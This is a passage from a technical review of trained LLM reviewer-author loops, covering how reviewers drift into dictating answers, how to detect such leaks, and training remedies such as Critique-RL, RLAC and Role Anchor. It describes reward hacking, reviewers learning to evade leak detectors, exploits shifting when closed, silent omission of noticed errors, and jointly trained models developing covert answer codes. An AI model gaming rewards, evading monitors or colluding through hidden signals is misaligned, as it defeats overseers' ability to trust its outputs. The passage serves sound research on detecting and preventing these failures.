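This count is too high if it includes drafts that were already correct, because a reviewer that confirms "198 euros" is only repeating the author's result. Zeng and colleagues avoided most of this problem by counting only drafts with a wrong final answer. But such a draft can still contain the right answer. An author might calculate 198 and then give 200 as its final answer, and a critique that points back to 198 only picks one of the author's own results. The search should therefore also cover the draft, and count only answers that first appear in the critique.

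String matching can also flag harmless text and miss real leaks. If the answer is 2, a mention of "step 2" counts as a leak. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to develop research ideas from published papers, searched their output for traces of hidden guidance. Many matches were false alarms, such as the word "criterion" in ordinary academic use. After the researchers discounted these, five of their six prompting strategies leaked in at most 2 per cent of outputs. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) searched a model's solutions for twelve phrases, including "according to the hint". In one experiment, where matches were rare, the researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol check every use of "hint" and "reference", and it found nine leaks that the search had missed.

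A search works best when the answer has only one written form. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a search for competition problems with whole-number answers, but a judge model for multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, whose answers can take many forms. In either case, someone should check a sample by hand. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) validates its leak detectors against 205 hand-labelled sentences from three benchmarks, then recalculates its main score without the leaked cases.

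### Auditing critiques with a second model

A judge model can recognize a paraphrased answer. Cupiał and colleagues gave an outside judge the correct solution, the student's answer and the teacher's feedback, and asked whether the feedback leaked confidential information that trivially helped the student. They audited every teacher with one student, Gemma 4 26B, on mathematics problems and language puzzles. The leakage rate never exceeded 5 per cent. Teachers with no reference answer leaked consistently less than those with the answer or a full solution, though the differences were mostly among smaller models. Nobody had trained the teachers on revision success, so these rates show only how much they leaked before such training.

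A leak rate that is low per message can be high per problem, because a student may receive several messages on the same problem. A student that needs all ten attempts receives nine. If each message had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking, 37 per cent of such students would see at least one leak. Some messages also reach more readers than others. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, 13 per cent of the prepared messages pointed indirectly to the right option, but they accounted for 17 per cent of the times a learner received feedback. An audit should count leaks by problem and by how often learners receive them, as well as by message.

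The judge's definition of a leak can matter more than the judge's ability. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) tells its judge to flag a stated answer or an equivalent expression, but to pass methods and "partial setups". That judge would pass the critique that Xie and colleagues' reviewer wrote for the problem about numbers in a circle, even though the critique supplied the whole algorithm. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes "answer-equivalent" leaks, which are conclusions that determine the answer without stating it. None of the hints in its audit copied an answer directly, but some contained answer-equivalent leaks.

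A judge can also flag different messages as leaks under two versions of its prompt, and a high rate of agreement can hide this. In one group of hints in the same audit, the verdicts under two prompts matched 99.83 per cent of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was zero. Nearly every hint was judged clean under both prompts, and no hint was flagged under both. An audit of rare leaks should therefore report how often two judges flag the same message.

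### Recovering the answer from the critique alone

If a reader can find the answer from a message without seeing the question, the message must contain the answer in some form. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to check a small model that writes hints for larger models answering multiple-choice questions about images. The small model gives its hint before any draft exists, so it is an adviser rather than a reviewer. It was trained on hints from a model that had seen the right answers, so there was a real risk that its own hints would leak them.

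Hou and colleagues trained simple text classifiers to pick the right option out of four without seeing the question or the image. Classifiers given only the options scored 25 to 27 per cent, and those also given the hint scored 22 to 30 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. None of the hints produced a statistically significant improvement.

The researchers then tried more capable readers. They gave the larger models the question, the options and the hint, but withheld the image:

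| Model | No image, no hint | No image, with hint | Image and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50.8% | 53.2% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49.0% | 53.5% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 50.7% | 54.4% | 88.1% |

The hints added 2 to 5 points, so they contained a mild clue. But they didn't give away the answers, because the models still needed the image to do well.

This test can be adapted to a review loop by giving a model the critique without the task or draft and asking for the final answer. In the coat problem, the model can get 198 from "take 10 per cent of 220 and subtract it from 220", but not from "the cut applies to the raised price". The test therefore catches the first critique, a proposed repair that a search for "198" would miss.

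Checking whether a reader can get the answer from the critique alone can give false alarms, because a critique may restate so much of the problem that a capable reader solves it independently. A weaker reader reduces this risk but may miss leaked answers. Before trusting a negative result, researchers should plant answers in some critiques and confirm that the reader finds them.

Hou and colleagues also looked at questions that the hint writer answered wrongly. If its hints passed on its own answers, the larger models should have picked its wrong option more often with hints than without. They didn't in any of twelve comparisons. Testing without hints is essential because the larger models picked the same wrong option 23 to 49 per cent of the time even then. The same check works for a reviewer if researchers can find out what it would answer by itself.

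### Masking the answer

Removing the answer from many critiques, as in the earlier test on the coat problem, shows how much of the improvement depends on content that the reviewer supplied. The author revises the same drafts under three conditions. The figures here are invented:

| What the author receives | Right after revision |
|---|---|
| A second attempt with no critique | 40% |
| The critique with answer-bearing words masked | 45% |
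| The full critique | 60% |

The full critique adds 20 points, but only 5 remain after masking, so the other 15 came from content the reviewer supplied. If the masked critiques had led to 58 per cent, the reviewer might still have stated many answers, but the author would hardly have needed them.

The mask has to cover every form of the answer. Jiang and colleagues hide every way of writing the correct option in a multiple-choice question and every accepted answer to a factual question. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) scans each finished message and masks any passage that reveals the answer.

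A thorough mask also removes legitimate explanation. "220 − 22 = 198" gives the answer but also shows that the cut applies to the raised price. Losing that explanation may account for part of the 15 points. *CriticGen* (2026) suggests that the effect can be large. Its model writes a score, a reason, a suggestion and a revised answer. It improved 73.5 per cent of answers after full training, 60.5 per cent when the training data left out the reasons, and a similar 61.6 per cent when they left out the suggestions. Because the experiment removed these parts from the training data rather than from finished critiques, it gives only a rough idea of what masking might remove.

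One control is to mask the same number of words elsewhere in the critique. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the author then gets 52 per cent of answers right. Masking unrelated text lowers accuracy by 8 points, so only about 7 of the 15 lost points are specific to the answer-bearing words. A stricter control replaces the right answer with a wrong one. If the author adopts the wrong answer, it is copying, but if it detects the conflict with the rest of the critique, it is doing some checking. Cao and colleagues tested their reader in a similar way, using altered passages.

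Sending the author only the reviewer's verdict avoids having to decide which words to mask. *CriticGEC* (2026) tried this with a reviewer for Chinese grammar correction. On one test set, full critiques raised the author's score from 19.0 to 46.4, on a scale that penalizes wrong corrections more than missed errors. When the author received only "Incorrect; please try again", it found slightly more errors but made many more wrong corrections. The improvement therefore depended on the text of the critiques, but this doesn't prove that the reviewer dictated the corrections. In grammar correction, pointing to the wrong word and explaining the problem often comes close to giving the correction. The verdict-only test is more informative when the author still improves, because it can't have copied the answer from the reviewer, except on yes-or-no questions, where the verdict gives away the answer.

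Masking can give a different result if researchers measure what the author learns instead of what it produces while it can see the critique. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* trained a student on solutions revised with feedback, then tested it without feedback. The student averaged 54.6 per cent when the feedback had included both a critique and the answer, 53.7 with only the critique, 53.1 with a generic message and 48.7 with only the answer. The researchers suggest that the student given only answers learned to state them without the reasoning. Dictation could therefore account for most of the improvement within a review loop and still make the author worse at working alone.

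### Swapping partners

In a partner swap, researchers pair the trained reviewer with several other authors, and the trained author with an untrained reviewer. They should also measure how well the reviewer solves the problems alone. If the reviewer is dictating solutions, the system should be about as accurate as the reviewer alone, whichever author copies them. Accuracy should depend much more on the author if the reviewer is only reviewing, as it did among Cupiał and colleagues' untrained pairs.

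Accuracy can fall after a swap for reasons other than drift. In Cupiał and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which involved no training, a given student's final accuracy differed by 15.8 points on average between the best and worst teachers. Reviewers can also specialize for good reasons. Kim and colleagues update their reviewer as the author learns, because advice that helped an earlier author may be redundant for a stronger one. A reviewer that succeeds with a new partner, as Xie and colleagues' reviewer did with GPT-4o, may still be dictating answers, because dictated answers can help a new partner too.

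Researchers can also keep the same author but give it a critique of a different attempt at the same problem. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* did this with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on difficult multiple-choice science questions. With sixteen attempts per question, Phi-4 got at least one right on 83.8 per cent of questions without critiques and on 90.4 per cent with critiques of its own drafts. When one randomly chosen critique was reused for all sixteen drafts, the figure was 87.4 per cent, so more than half of the gain remained. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* interprets this transfer as a sign of generally useful guidance. That may be right, but a critique that named the correct option would transfer too, so someone still has to read the critiques that work on every draft to see whether they give away the answer.

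### Tracking judging accuracy during training

Researchers can ask each saved version of the reviewer for verdicts on the same drafts, half of them right and half wrong. They can then plot how often it accepts wrong drafts and how often it rejects right ones, alongside revision success. Both error rates matter because a reviewer that rejects everything will be 80 per cent accurate if 80 per cent of the drafts are wrong.

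If revision success rises while judging accuracy stays flat or falls, better judgement doesn't explain the improvement. Dictation might explain it, but so might extra attempts or fewer harmful suggestions, so a fall in judging accuracy doesn't prove dictation. Dictation can also occur without such a fall, as the earlier results for reviewers and tutors showed.

Plotting the reviewer's own success at solving the problems as a third curve helps to separate these cases, because a model can judge solutions well even when it solves problems poorly. In the critique-guided distillation study, a teacher model continued students' wrong solutions and reached the right answer 7 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the starting point. Yet 73 to 81 per cent of the errors it flagged were real, regardless of how often its continuations succeeded. If a system's revision success follows the reviewer's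 solving ability while judging accuracy stays flat, the system is worth checking for dictation.

### Planting errors in drafts

A tester can plant an error by changing one step of a correct solution. In the coat problem, for example, the new step could take 10 per cent of the old price. The tester then records whether the reviewer names the error and whether it supplies replacement text. A reviewer that repeatedly replaces the solution without naming the error is writing instead of reviewing. A reviewer that names the error and also supplies replacement text is harder to classify, and masking that text would show whether the author needed it.

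A reviewer may notice an error and not mention it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models silently recover from mistakes planted in their reasoning and still reach the right answer. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of recommendation systems, gave models requests with false premises. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the model identified the false premise in its reasoning but not in its final answer. So if a critique leaves out an error, the author hasn't been told about it, but the reviewer may still have noticed it.

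Reviewers can also pass the test by listing every possible fault. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for including the criticisms that humans had made, and it learned to produce far too many. After they changed the reward to discourage this, longer training taught it to repeat the same criticism. The test therefore needs to include some unaltered drafts and count false alarms and repeated criticisms. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the author's real ones, so a reviewer that does well on the test may still review poorly in use.

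### Leaks that are hard to catch

A critique can supply the decisive step without stating the final answer. In one of Cupiał and colleagues' sample dialogues, the student must infer how one grid turns into another. The student saw that the output contained four copies of a shape arranged in a cross, but turned some of them the wrong way. The teacher replied with the correct orientation of all four, so the student only had to draw the result. Searching the feedback for the output grid would find nothing, and a reader without the puzzle couldn't reconstruct the grid from the feedback. Masking the orientations, or giving the feedback to a model too weak to infer the rule, would show how much the student depended on them.

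Detailed feedback is especially likely to reveal the answer. In the study of educational feedback, the model had instructions not to reveal answers, but 29 messages did so indirectly. Of these, 18 came from two of the six designs, one that called for concrete revision steps and one that called for every element of the reasoning.

Examples and test cases can reveal answers too. "For the input 3, 1, 2, your program should print 6" is a normal bug report, but enough of these would let an author hard-code the outputs. Reviewers that read test results may also pass on more than they should. *Avalon-M1* reports that 60 of the model's training environments returned some form of the reference solution to it, often in feedback or error messages. One listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission. Running the revised program on inputs that the critique doesn't mention can detect this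 kind of leak.

The hardest case is a reviewer trained against the detector. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model that writes prompts. Without a constraint on leaks, the optimizer found guidelines that made the prompt writer, which had behaved well at first, include the reference answer. The researchers added a detector based on surface overlap, but it misses paraphrases and solutions phrased as questions. In the coat problem, "Is 22 less than 220 the new price?" could earn the reward and pass the detector. *Avalon-M1* reports that closing one leak often moved the exploit elsewhere.

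A fall in the leakage rate is weak evidence that the reviewer is leaking less if the detector that measured it also contributed to the reward. Researchers need at least one test that training never used. Replacing the answers in critiques with wrong ones is a good choice because it measures how the author uses the critique. If detected leaks fall but the author still adopts the wrong answers as often as before, the reviewer has probably learned to evade the detector.

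### A minimal test set for a deployed system

Operators of a deployed system rarely know the right answers to users' requests, so they need a fixed set of problems with known answers that resemble real use. They should use this set to compare revisions made with the full critique, a masked critique and no critique. A set of 200 problems is too small to measure modest effects, because a success rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 points. With 1,400 problems, the margin would be less than 3 points.

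Researchers should also test the reviewer on about 100 drafts with planted errors and 100 correct drafts, and record its verdict, the error it names and any replacement text it writes for each. These records can also be used to measure how accurately the reviewer judges drafts, without a separate test.

For real requests, operators can measure how much of the new text in a revision also appears in the critique, much as Gandhi and colleagues did with program code. A second model can then audit the cases with the most overlap, along with a random sample to catch paraphrases, which the overlap measure can miss. A person should check some of the second model's decisions.

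Operators should run all of these tests before the reviewer's first training and again after every update to either model. Without the earlier results, they could find that a reviewer dictates answers but couldn't tell whether it learned to do so in training.

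## Training reviewers to stay reviewers

To keep a reviewer from taking over the author's work, developers can change the reward, add a penalty that preserves the effect of the role prompt, restrict what a critique may contain, or train the author to work without critiques. Researchers have tried all four, but mostly to improve the output rather than to stop role drift. As a result, some of these methods protect the reviewer's judgement but still let the reviewer dictate what the author writes.

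### Rewarding correct verdicts

Xi and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter reviewer on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for successful revisions. When they rewarded the revision's score, or its improvement over the draft, the reviewer became too cautious, protecting right answers but repairing few wrong ones. When they gave five times as much reward for repairing a wrong draft as for keeping a right one, the reviewer became too aggressive and repaired more drafts, but it still spoiled right ones.

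Under all three rewards, the reviewer got better at recognizing either correct drafts or incorrect ones, and worse at recognizing the other kind. You would expect this if training had changed how readily the reviewer objected, rather than how well it could tell the two apart.

Their remedy, Critique-RL, has two stages. In the first, the reviewer earns 1 if its verdict on the draft is correct and 0 otherwise, and the revision doesn't count. In the second, the reward is

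r = R(y1) + 0.2 · r_verdict

where R(y1) is 1 for a right revision and r_verdict is the reward from the first stage. A further penalty discourages the reviewer from moving away from the model that the first stage produced. The author stays frozen throughout.

The results below are for 7-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The third row uses the method of Xie and colleagues, which rewards only successful revisions.

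| Reviewer | Right after revision | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Then trained on revision success | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Then trained in two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% |

A test with the 3-billion-parameter reviewer shows why the second stage still needs the verdict reward. On AQuA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, judging accuracy was 68.2 per cent after the first stage. When the second stage rewarded only revision success and had no penalty for moving away from the first-stage model, accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, about the same as after imitation. With both the verdict reward and the penalty, it instead rose to 69.9 per cent. On MATH, the reviewer trained without either lost only one point, so the damage depends on the task.

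Critique-RL does not stop the reviewer from dictating answers, however. In the coat problem, the critique "Wrong. The coat costs 198 euros" earns the maximum reward of 1.2 if the author copies the answer, while a correct verdict with a clear explanation earns only 0.2 if the author then makes a mistake. Training a reviewer to judge may also make it better at solving problems, as Wang and colleagues found, which would give it more right answers to dictate. Xi and colleagues do not report how often their critiques contained the answer.

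The remedy takes fairly little extra work. It adds a 500-step training stage but needs no new labels, because the program that grades revisions can also grade drafts. However, it requires tasks on which a draft is clearly right or wrong, which excludes most writing.

### Scoring the critique and revision together

For writing tasks, Kim and colleagues use a reward called TAIScore. A judge model with 120 billion parameters reads the task, draft, critique and revision, then gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of four criteria:

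- *Critique quality:* whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and actionable.
- *Adherence:* whether the author followed it.
- *Targeted improvement:* whether the revision is better on the point the critique raised.
- *Faithfulness:* whether the critique and the revision still fit the task.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this score is used as the reward. The aim is to withhold credit when a capable author improves its draft for reasons unrelated to the critique.

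Kim and colleagues compared TAIScore with two simpler rewards. The outcome-only reward compares the revision with the draft, and the critique-only reward rates the critique. The table gives scores on WritingBench, where the untrained author's drafts scored 72.33. The right-hand column gives scores for new drafts that the author wrote without a critique, after it was trained to prefer its improved revisions.

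| Source of critiques | Revisions before author training | Drafts after author training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter model | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Reviewer with outcome-only reward | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Reviewer with critique-only reward | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Reviewer with TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| TAIScore, reviewer and author trained in turns | – | 76.72 |

TAIScore did best, but most of the rise from 72.33 to 76.72 doesn't depend on it, since the outcome-only reward achieved 3.30 of the 4.39 points. After author training, the two rewards differed by only 0.33 points, and each method's score comes from one trained model. Human raters preferred drafts from training in turns to those from ordinary TAIScore training on 36 of 50 tasks, with 8 ties, but they did not compare TAIScore with the outcome-only reward.

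Rewarding adherence is reasonable because good advice is useless to an author that can't carry it out. In one example, a large reviewer recommended redesigning a martial-arts story, with changes to its symbolism, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge gave this critique 9.00 and a smaller reviewer's critique 8.33. The author made only a few of the large reviewer's changes and scored 3.50 for adherence. The smaller reviewer recommended limited changes, such as adding a rival, and the author scored 8.75 for adherence.

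The same reward could also encourage dictation, because a request is easiest to follow when it comes with the text to insert. Suppose the reviewer correctly calls the story's ending weak and supplies a better closing paragraph, which the author pastes in. The critique could score highly on all four criteria, because it is accurate and specific, the author followed it, the ending improved and the story still fits the task. The reviewer's prompt includes the instruction "Do not rewrite the response", but the judge's instructions don't penalize a critique that does.

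The published results don't settle whether the reviewer dictated text to the author. Critiques written for the draft being revised led to revisions that scored 75.11, while critiques taken from other tasks led to 72.88. The content of the critique therefore mattered, but it would also have mattered if the critique contained ready-made text. A reviewer trained with the 8-billion-parameter author helped that author more than reviewers trained with smaller authors did, by 0.88 to 1.34 points. This is weak evidence against dictation, because the benefit of dictated text should depend less on which author receives it. Measuring how much of each revision was copied word for word from the critique would be more informative. If the overlap were high, the judge could ignore copied text when it scores adherence, or the developer could add a penalty like the one that reduced leakage in Dinucu-Jianu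 and colleagues' tutors.

### Rewarding only confirmed flaws

*RLAC* (2025) removes the reviewer's reward for helping the author. The reviewer reads a draft and names one likely flaw, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program will fail. An outside checker tests that point. The reviewer earns 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it isn't, and the author gets the opposite score.

The reviewer's critique goes to the checker and the author never revises the draft, so the reviewer cannot dictate changes to anyone. The models' rewards are also opposed, so neither gains by making the other's job easier.

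The main benefit in the experiments was fewer checks. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent with 76,800 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 per cent with 438,949 checks.

Freezing the reviewer, a seemingly simpler way to prevent role drift, had drawbacks in the experiments. In programming, the share of a frozen reviewer's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds, as the author learned to avoid the flaws the reviewer looked for. The share stayed above 39 per cent for a reviewer that kept learning. In biographies, the author trained against a frozen reviewer made fewer mistakes partly by saying less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 when the reviewer kept learning.

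The remedy depends on the checker. When the researchers replaced its results with random ones, the share of correct facts in a smaller model's biographies fell slightly below its starting level. The reward also covers only part of a reviewer's job. The reviewer must name a flaw even in a perfect draft, gets no reward for approving one, and never learns to explain a problem to an author. A developer could send the confirmed flaws to an author as critiques, but if the reviewer were then trained on the resulting revisions, it would again have an incentive to dictate.

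### Preserving the effect of the role prompt

Cao and colleagues keep the terminal reward and add a penalty, called Role Anchor, that applies when training changes how a model responds to its role prompt. They tested it on a planner and a reader, but the calculation would be the same for a reviewer.

Consider one point in a critique, where the reviewer has written the text h and is about to choose the next token, v. The model assigns v one probability under the role prompt and another under a neutral prompt without the role's restrictions. The role prompt's effect on v is the difference between their logarithms:

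u(v) = ln p(v | h, role prompt) − ln p(v | h, neutral prompt)

The role prompt multiplies the token's neutral probability by e^u(v), so the token becomes more likely when u(v) is positive.

Only the differences between tokens matter. If u rises by the same amount for every token, the relative preferences that the role prompt adds are unchanged. The next step removes any such common shift by subtracting the average over a set C of candidate tokens:

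ū(v) = u(v) − average of u over C

Cao and colleagues use the five tokens that the model currently considers most likely. They calculate the same quantity, ū_ref, for a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the average squared difference:

L = average over positions and tokens of (ū(v) − ū_ref(v))²

Training then maximizes the terminal reward minus λL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. L is zero when the role prompt has the same relative effect as before, and it rises if that effect weakens or strengthens.

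Suppose the reviewer in the coat problem has written "The cut should be", and the candidates are "recalculated", "22" and "larger". The role prompt forbids giving results. The probabilities here are invented, and each group of three numbers follows that order:

| Situation | Role prompt | Neutral prompt | Centred effect, ū | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.92, −1.16, 0.23 | 0 |
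| Role prompt has no effect | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| Less dictation under both prompts | 0.64, 0.04, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.92, −1.16, 0.23 | 0 |
| More dictation under both prompts | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.92, −1.16, 0.23 | 0 |

Before training, the role prompt doubles the probability of "recalculated", so u is ln 2, or 0.69. It cuts the probability of "22" to a quarter, so u is −1.39, and doesn't change the probability of "larger", so u is 0. The average is −0.23, and subtracting it gives the centred effects in the table. If training removes the role prompt's effect, all three become zero, and the penalty is (0.92² + 1.16² + 0.23²) / 3, or about 0.75.

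The row with less dictation shows the reason for centring. The reviewer has improved under both prompts, and the role prompt still doubles one probability and quarters another relative to the third token. Without centring, a penalty of about 0.05 would discourage this improvement.

The last row shows a weakness in Role Anchor. The probability of writing "22" under the role prompt has risen from 0.10 to 0.40, yet the penalty is zero because dictation has also become more common under the neutral prompt. Role Anchor preserves only the difference that the prompt makes, so the behaviour itself can still drift. In the planner experiment, the insertion rate stayed near its starting level despite this loophole, but a developer would still need to measure leakage directly.

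### The price of Role Anchor

The penalty lowered the reader's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points and the planner's by 25.3. Cao and colleagues estimate that the planner therefore lost 86 per cent of its gain from training. Training also took 18 to 22 per cent longer, because the frozen copy has to process each text under both prompts.

A weak penalty may be enough for the reader. In a comparison of several strengths, λ = 0.02 raised the rate at which the reader followed altered evidence from 75 to 90 per cent, and its accuracy from 34 to 41 per cent. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy without making the reader follow the evidence much more closely.

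The planner's insertion rate fell almost steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell at intermediate strengths, then partly recovered to 35 per cent at λ = 1. Cao and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty forced the planner to find a legitimate strategy. Chance could also explain the recovery, because the test had only 200 questions and the planner scored 29.7 per cent at the same λ in the main experiment. The reader's results varied even more. Without a penalty, it scored 34 per cent in this comparison and 44.7 per cent in the main experiment, so small differences between strengths are weak evidence of a real effect.

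Cao and colleagues also examined whether the penalty blocks role drift specifically or just slows all learning. They defined a drift direction by averaging the parameter changes from the epochs when drift was strongest in the unpenalized models, then measured how closely each model's changes followed it. The planner model scored +0.50 without the penalty and −0.06 with it. The reader model scored +0.22 without the penalty and +0.006 with it.

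The positive scores are unsurprising, since the researchers derived the direction from those unpenalized runs. The scores near zero show that the penalized models did not move in the drift direction. But almost any unrelated change would also score near zero in a model with so many parameters, so this doesn't prove that the penalty didn't interfere with useful learning. The penalized reader's continued improvement at its task is better evidence of that.

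Role Anchor requires access to the model's weights and token probabilities, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. It also needs a role prompt that works before training. If a reviewer dictates as often under its role prompt as under a neutral one, the role prompt has no useful effect for Role Anchor to preserve.

### Restricting what a critique can contain

A developer can also replace free text with a form. In the coat problem, the reviewer could choose "wrong" as its verdict, "2" as the step and "percentage of the wrong amount" as the type of error. The author would still have to redo the calculation.

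Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, built a system of this kind for an adviser that guides a frozen model before that model starts work. The adviser selects a strategy, tools and general instructions from fixed lists. A teacher model that has seen the right answers prepares the training examples. To prevent leaks, the teacher can only choose among the general instructions, which may not contain names, dates or values from a particular problem.

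This worked well with a capable partner. On questions about company finances, a commercial research agent met 56.6 per cent of the grading criteria with advice and 52.9 per cent without it. In a separate test, removing the general instructions from the form eliminated the whole benefit.

A weaker partner needed more specific help. In a simulated online shop, a 4-billion-parameter model had to find a product and select options such as size and colour. Advisers that only chose a strategy raised its score by at most 3.65 points, and adding general instructions at first lowered the score. Koyluoglu then added a field for the required options, which the system turned into commands such as "you MUST click the size button labelled 'xx-large'". With the final form, the score rose from 54.6 to 63.4. However, the adviser was now extracting the options from the shopping request, which was part of its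 partner's job. A form therefore prevents the adviser from taking over only if none of its fields can hold the partner's work.

A less obvious risk of joint training is that the reviewer and author could develop a code for passing answers. Suppose the reviewer's form offers two verdicts, ten step numbers and twenty types of error. That allows 400 possible messages, which is too few to transmit a program but more than enough to identify one of four options in a multiple-choice question. Two models that learn together could come to use "step 3" as a signal for option C, a code that a frozen author couldn't learn.

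Another approach keeps free-text critiques but masks the answer in them. *In-Place Feedback* did this in experiments where an untrained model wrote the critiques. Masking during training would reduce the reward for dictation, but it wouldn't penalize dictation more than any other unhelpful critique. A reviewer with nothing better to offer might therefore keep dictating, or learn to reword answers so that the mask misses them.

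Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, tested a stricter arrangement, in which a message reaches the student only if it passes a check. Otherwise, the system sends a standard message. Three judge models assessed the results for 599 tutor replies, using a helpfulness scale from 1 to 2:

| Arrangement | Replies replaced | Leaks flagged by most judges | Helpfulness |
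|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 181 | 1.92 |
| Moderate check | 505 | 14 | 1.38 |
| Strict check | 581 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Different tutor model, no check | 0 | 19 | 1.90 |

The strict check eliminated the flagged leaks by replacing nearly everything the tutor wrote. A different model with a tutoring prompt had almost no flagged leaks and was almost as helpful as the unchecked tutor. Choosing a reviewer that seldom dictates may therefore be better than filtering one that often does, although training on revision success could still change the chosen reviewer's behavior.

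Checks based on wording were easy to defeat. After Kadir revised the rules, they classified all 200 development examples correctly but caught none of the leaks in a new set that used encoded answers. A model-based check caught 83 per cent of them. In a later test with 480 simulated attempts to extract answers, the full system reduced flagged leaks from 42 to 8. These figures may be too favourable, because the judge models flagged only about a tenth of the messages that most human raters considered leaks.

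### Training the author to work without critiques

Under the remaining remedy, the author may still receive too much help, but training aims to keep it from depending on that help. In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an author and a reviewer with shared weights. When the author fails a task, the reviewer writes a critique and the author tries again. Training then uses the revision as if the author had written it without the critique.

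This creates a mismatch, because the author might never have written some of that text by itself. Lin and colleagues therefore weight each token in the revision by

w = probability of the token without the critique / probability with the critique

and cap the weight so that no token counts too much. Suppose the author gives "198" a probability of 0.9 after reading a critique that states it, and 0.09 without the critique. The weight is 0.1, so copying "198" has little effect on training. A word that is equally likely with and without the critique has a weight of 1.

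The weight doesn't separate copied answers from valuable new ideas, since both may be unlikely without the critique, so it also slows learning from some of the best advice. The average weight rose during training, which suggests that the author gradually absorbed more of the advice in the critiques.

The resulting author did better on its own. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 75.3 per cent across five mathematics benchmarks, against 68.3 per cent after ordinary GRPO training. Removing the weights lowered the average across four groups of tasks from 69.8 to 67.8 per cent. This method directly trains the skill that a passive author would lose, whereas the remedy for ReMA's passive reasoner rewarded influence within the exchange. Its main drawback is longer training, because failed attempts lead to critiques and further attempts.

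It doesn't restrain the reviewer, which still receives a reward of 1 whenever the revision succeeds. The reviewer also writes only after the task's own scoring has shown that an attempt failed, so it doesn't learn to recognize a good draft. Its critiques became short, averaging 57 tokens on a set of simulated household tasks, where they raised the author's success rate from 90.5 to 95.0 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter reviewer achieved 94.5 per cent with 527 tokens. The short critiques might give precise advice or just tell the author what to do next. Lin and colleagues did not measure which was more common.

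### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Main cost | Tested on a reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward (Critique-RL) | Loss of judging accuracy | Extra training stage; needs clearly right or wrong drafts | Yes, with a frozen author |
| Joint score (TAIScore) | Credit for unrelated improvements | Large judge model for every revision | Yes, including joint training |
| Reward for confirmed flaws (RLAC) | Reward for dictation | Reliable outside checker; no training in giving advice | Yes, but its critiques never reached the author |
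| Role Anchor | Loss of the role prompt's effect | 7 to 25 points of accuracy; about a fifth more training time | No, on a planner and a reader |
| Fixed fields | Free-text answers | Less specific advice; a new form for each task | No, on an adviser |
| Masking | Copying of stated answers | Loss of some explanation | Only on an untrained reviewer |
| Release check | Delivery of detected leaks | Most messages replaced; less helpful | No, on untrained tutors |
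| Training without the critique (ICRL) | Author's dependence on critiques | Longer training | Yes, in joint training |

For tasks with checkable answers, the most promising combination is a verdict reward for the reviewer, a penalty for leaked answers, and training that requires the author to succeed without critiques. Each addresses a failure that the other two do not. The penalty would need to be set carefully, since Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutors generally helped less as the penalty grew.

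The smallest review loop that Zeng and colleagues trained would be a good place to test these remedies, because its reviewer often came to state the answer first. Repeating that training with each remedy alone, and then with the combination, would show how much each reduces dictation and how much it lowers accuracy.

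## What is left of independent oversight

A reviewer is independent if it did not produce the text it judges, its errors are not strongly correlated with the author's, and its reward does not depend on approving.

Dictation damages all three. Suppose that in the coat problem the reviewer makes its own mistake and dictates 202 euros. The author copies the figure, and the reviewer approves the revision in the next round. The reviewer has now judged its own answer, and whatever led it to 202 will probably make 202 look right again. The two models also share the error, even if different companies built them.

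A terminal reward always gives the reviewer a stake in the revision. A reviewer that leaves the writing to the author can earn that reward by finding faults in the author's work. But once the reviewer has dictated its best answer, it gains nothing by objecting, because it rates any alternative as less likely to be right. If an incomplete set of tests decides the reward, the reviewer also has no incentive to mention flaws that the tests miss.

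Researchers have studied how models judge their own text and how often different models make the same mistakes. None of these studies tested a drifted reviewer, so they give only indirect evidence about one.

### Better content, more undetected errors

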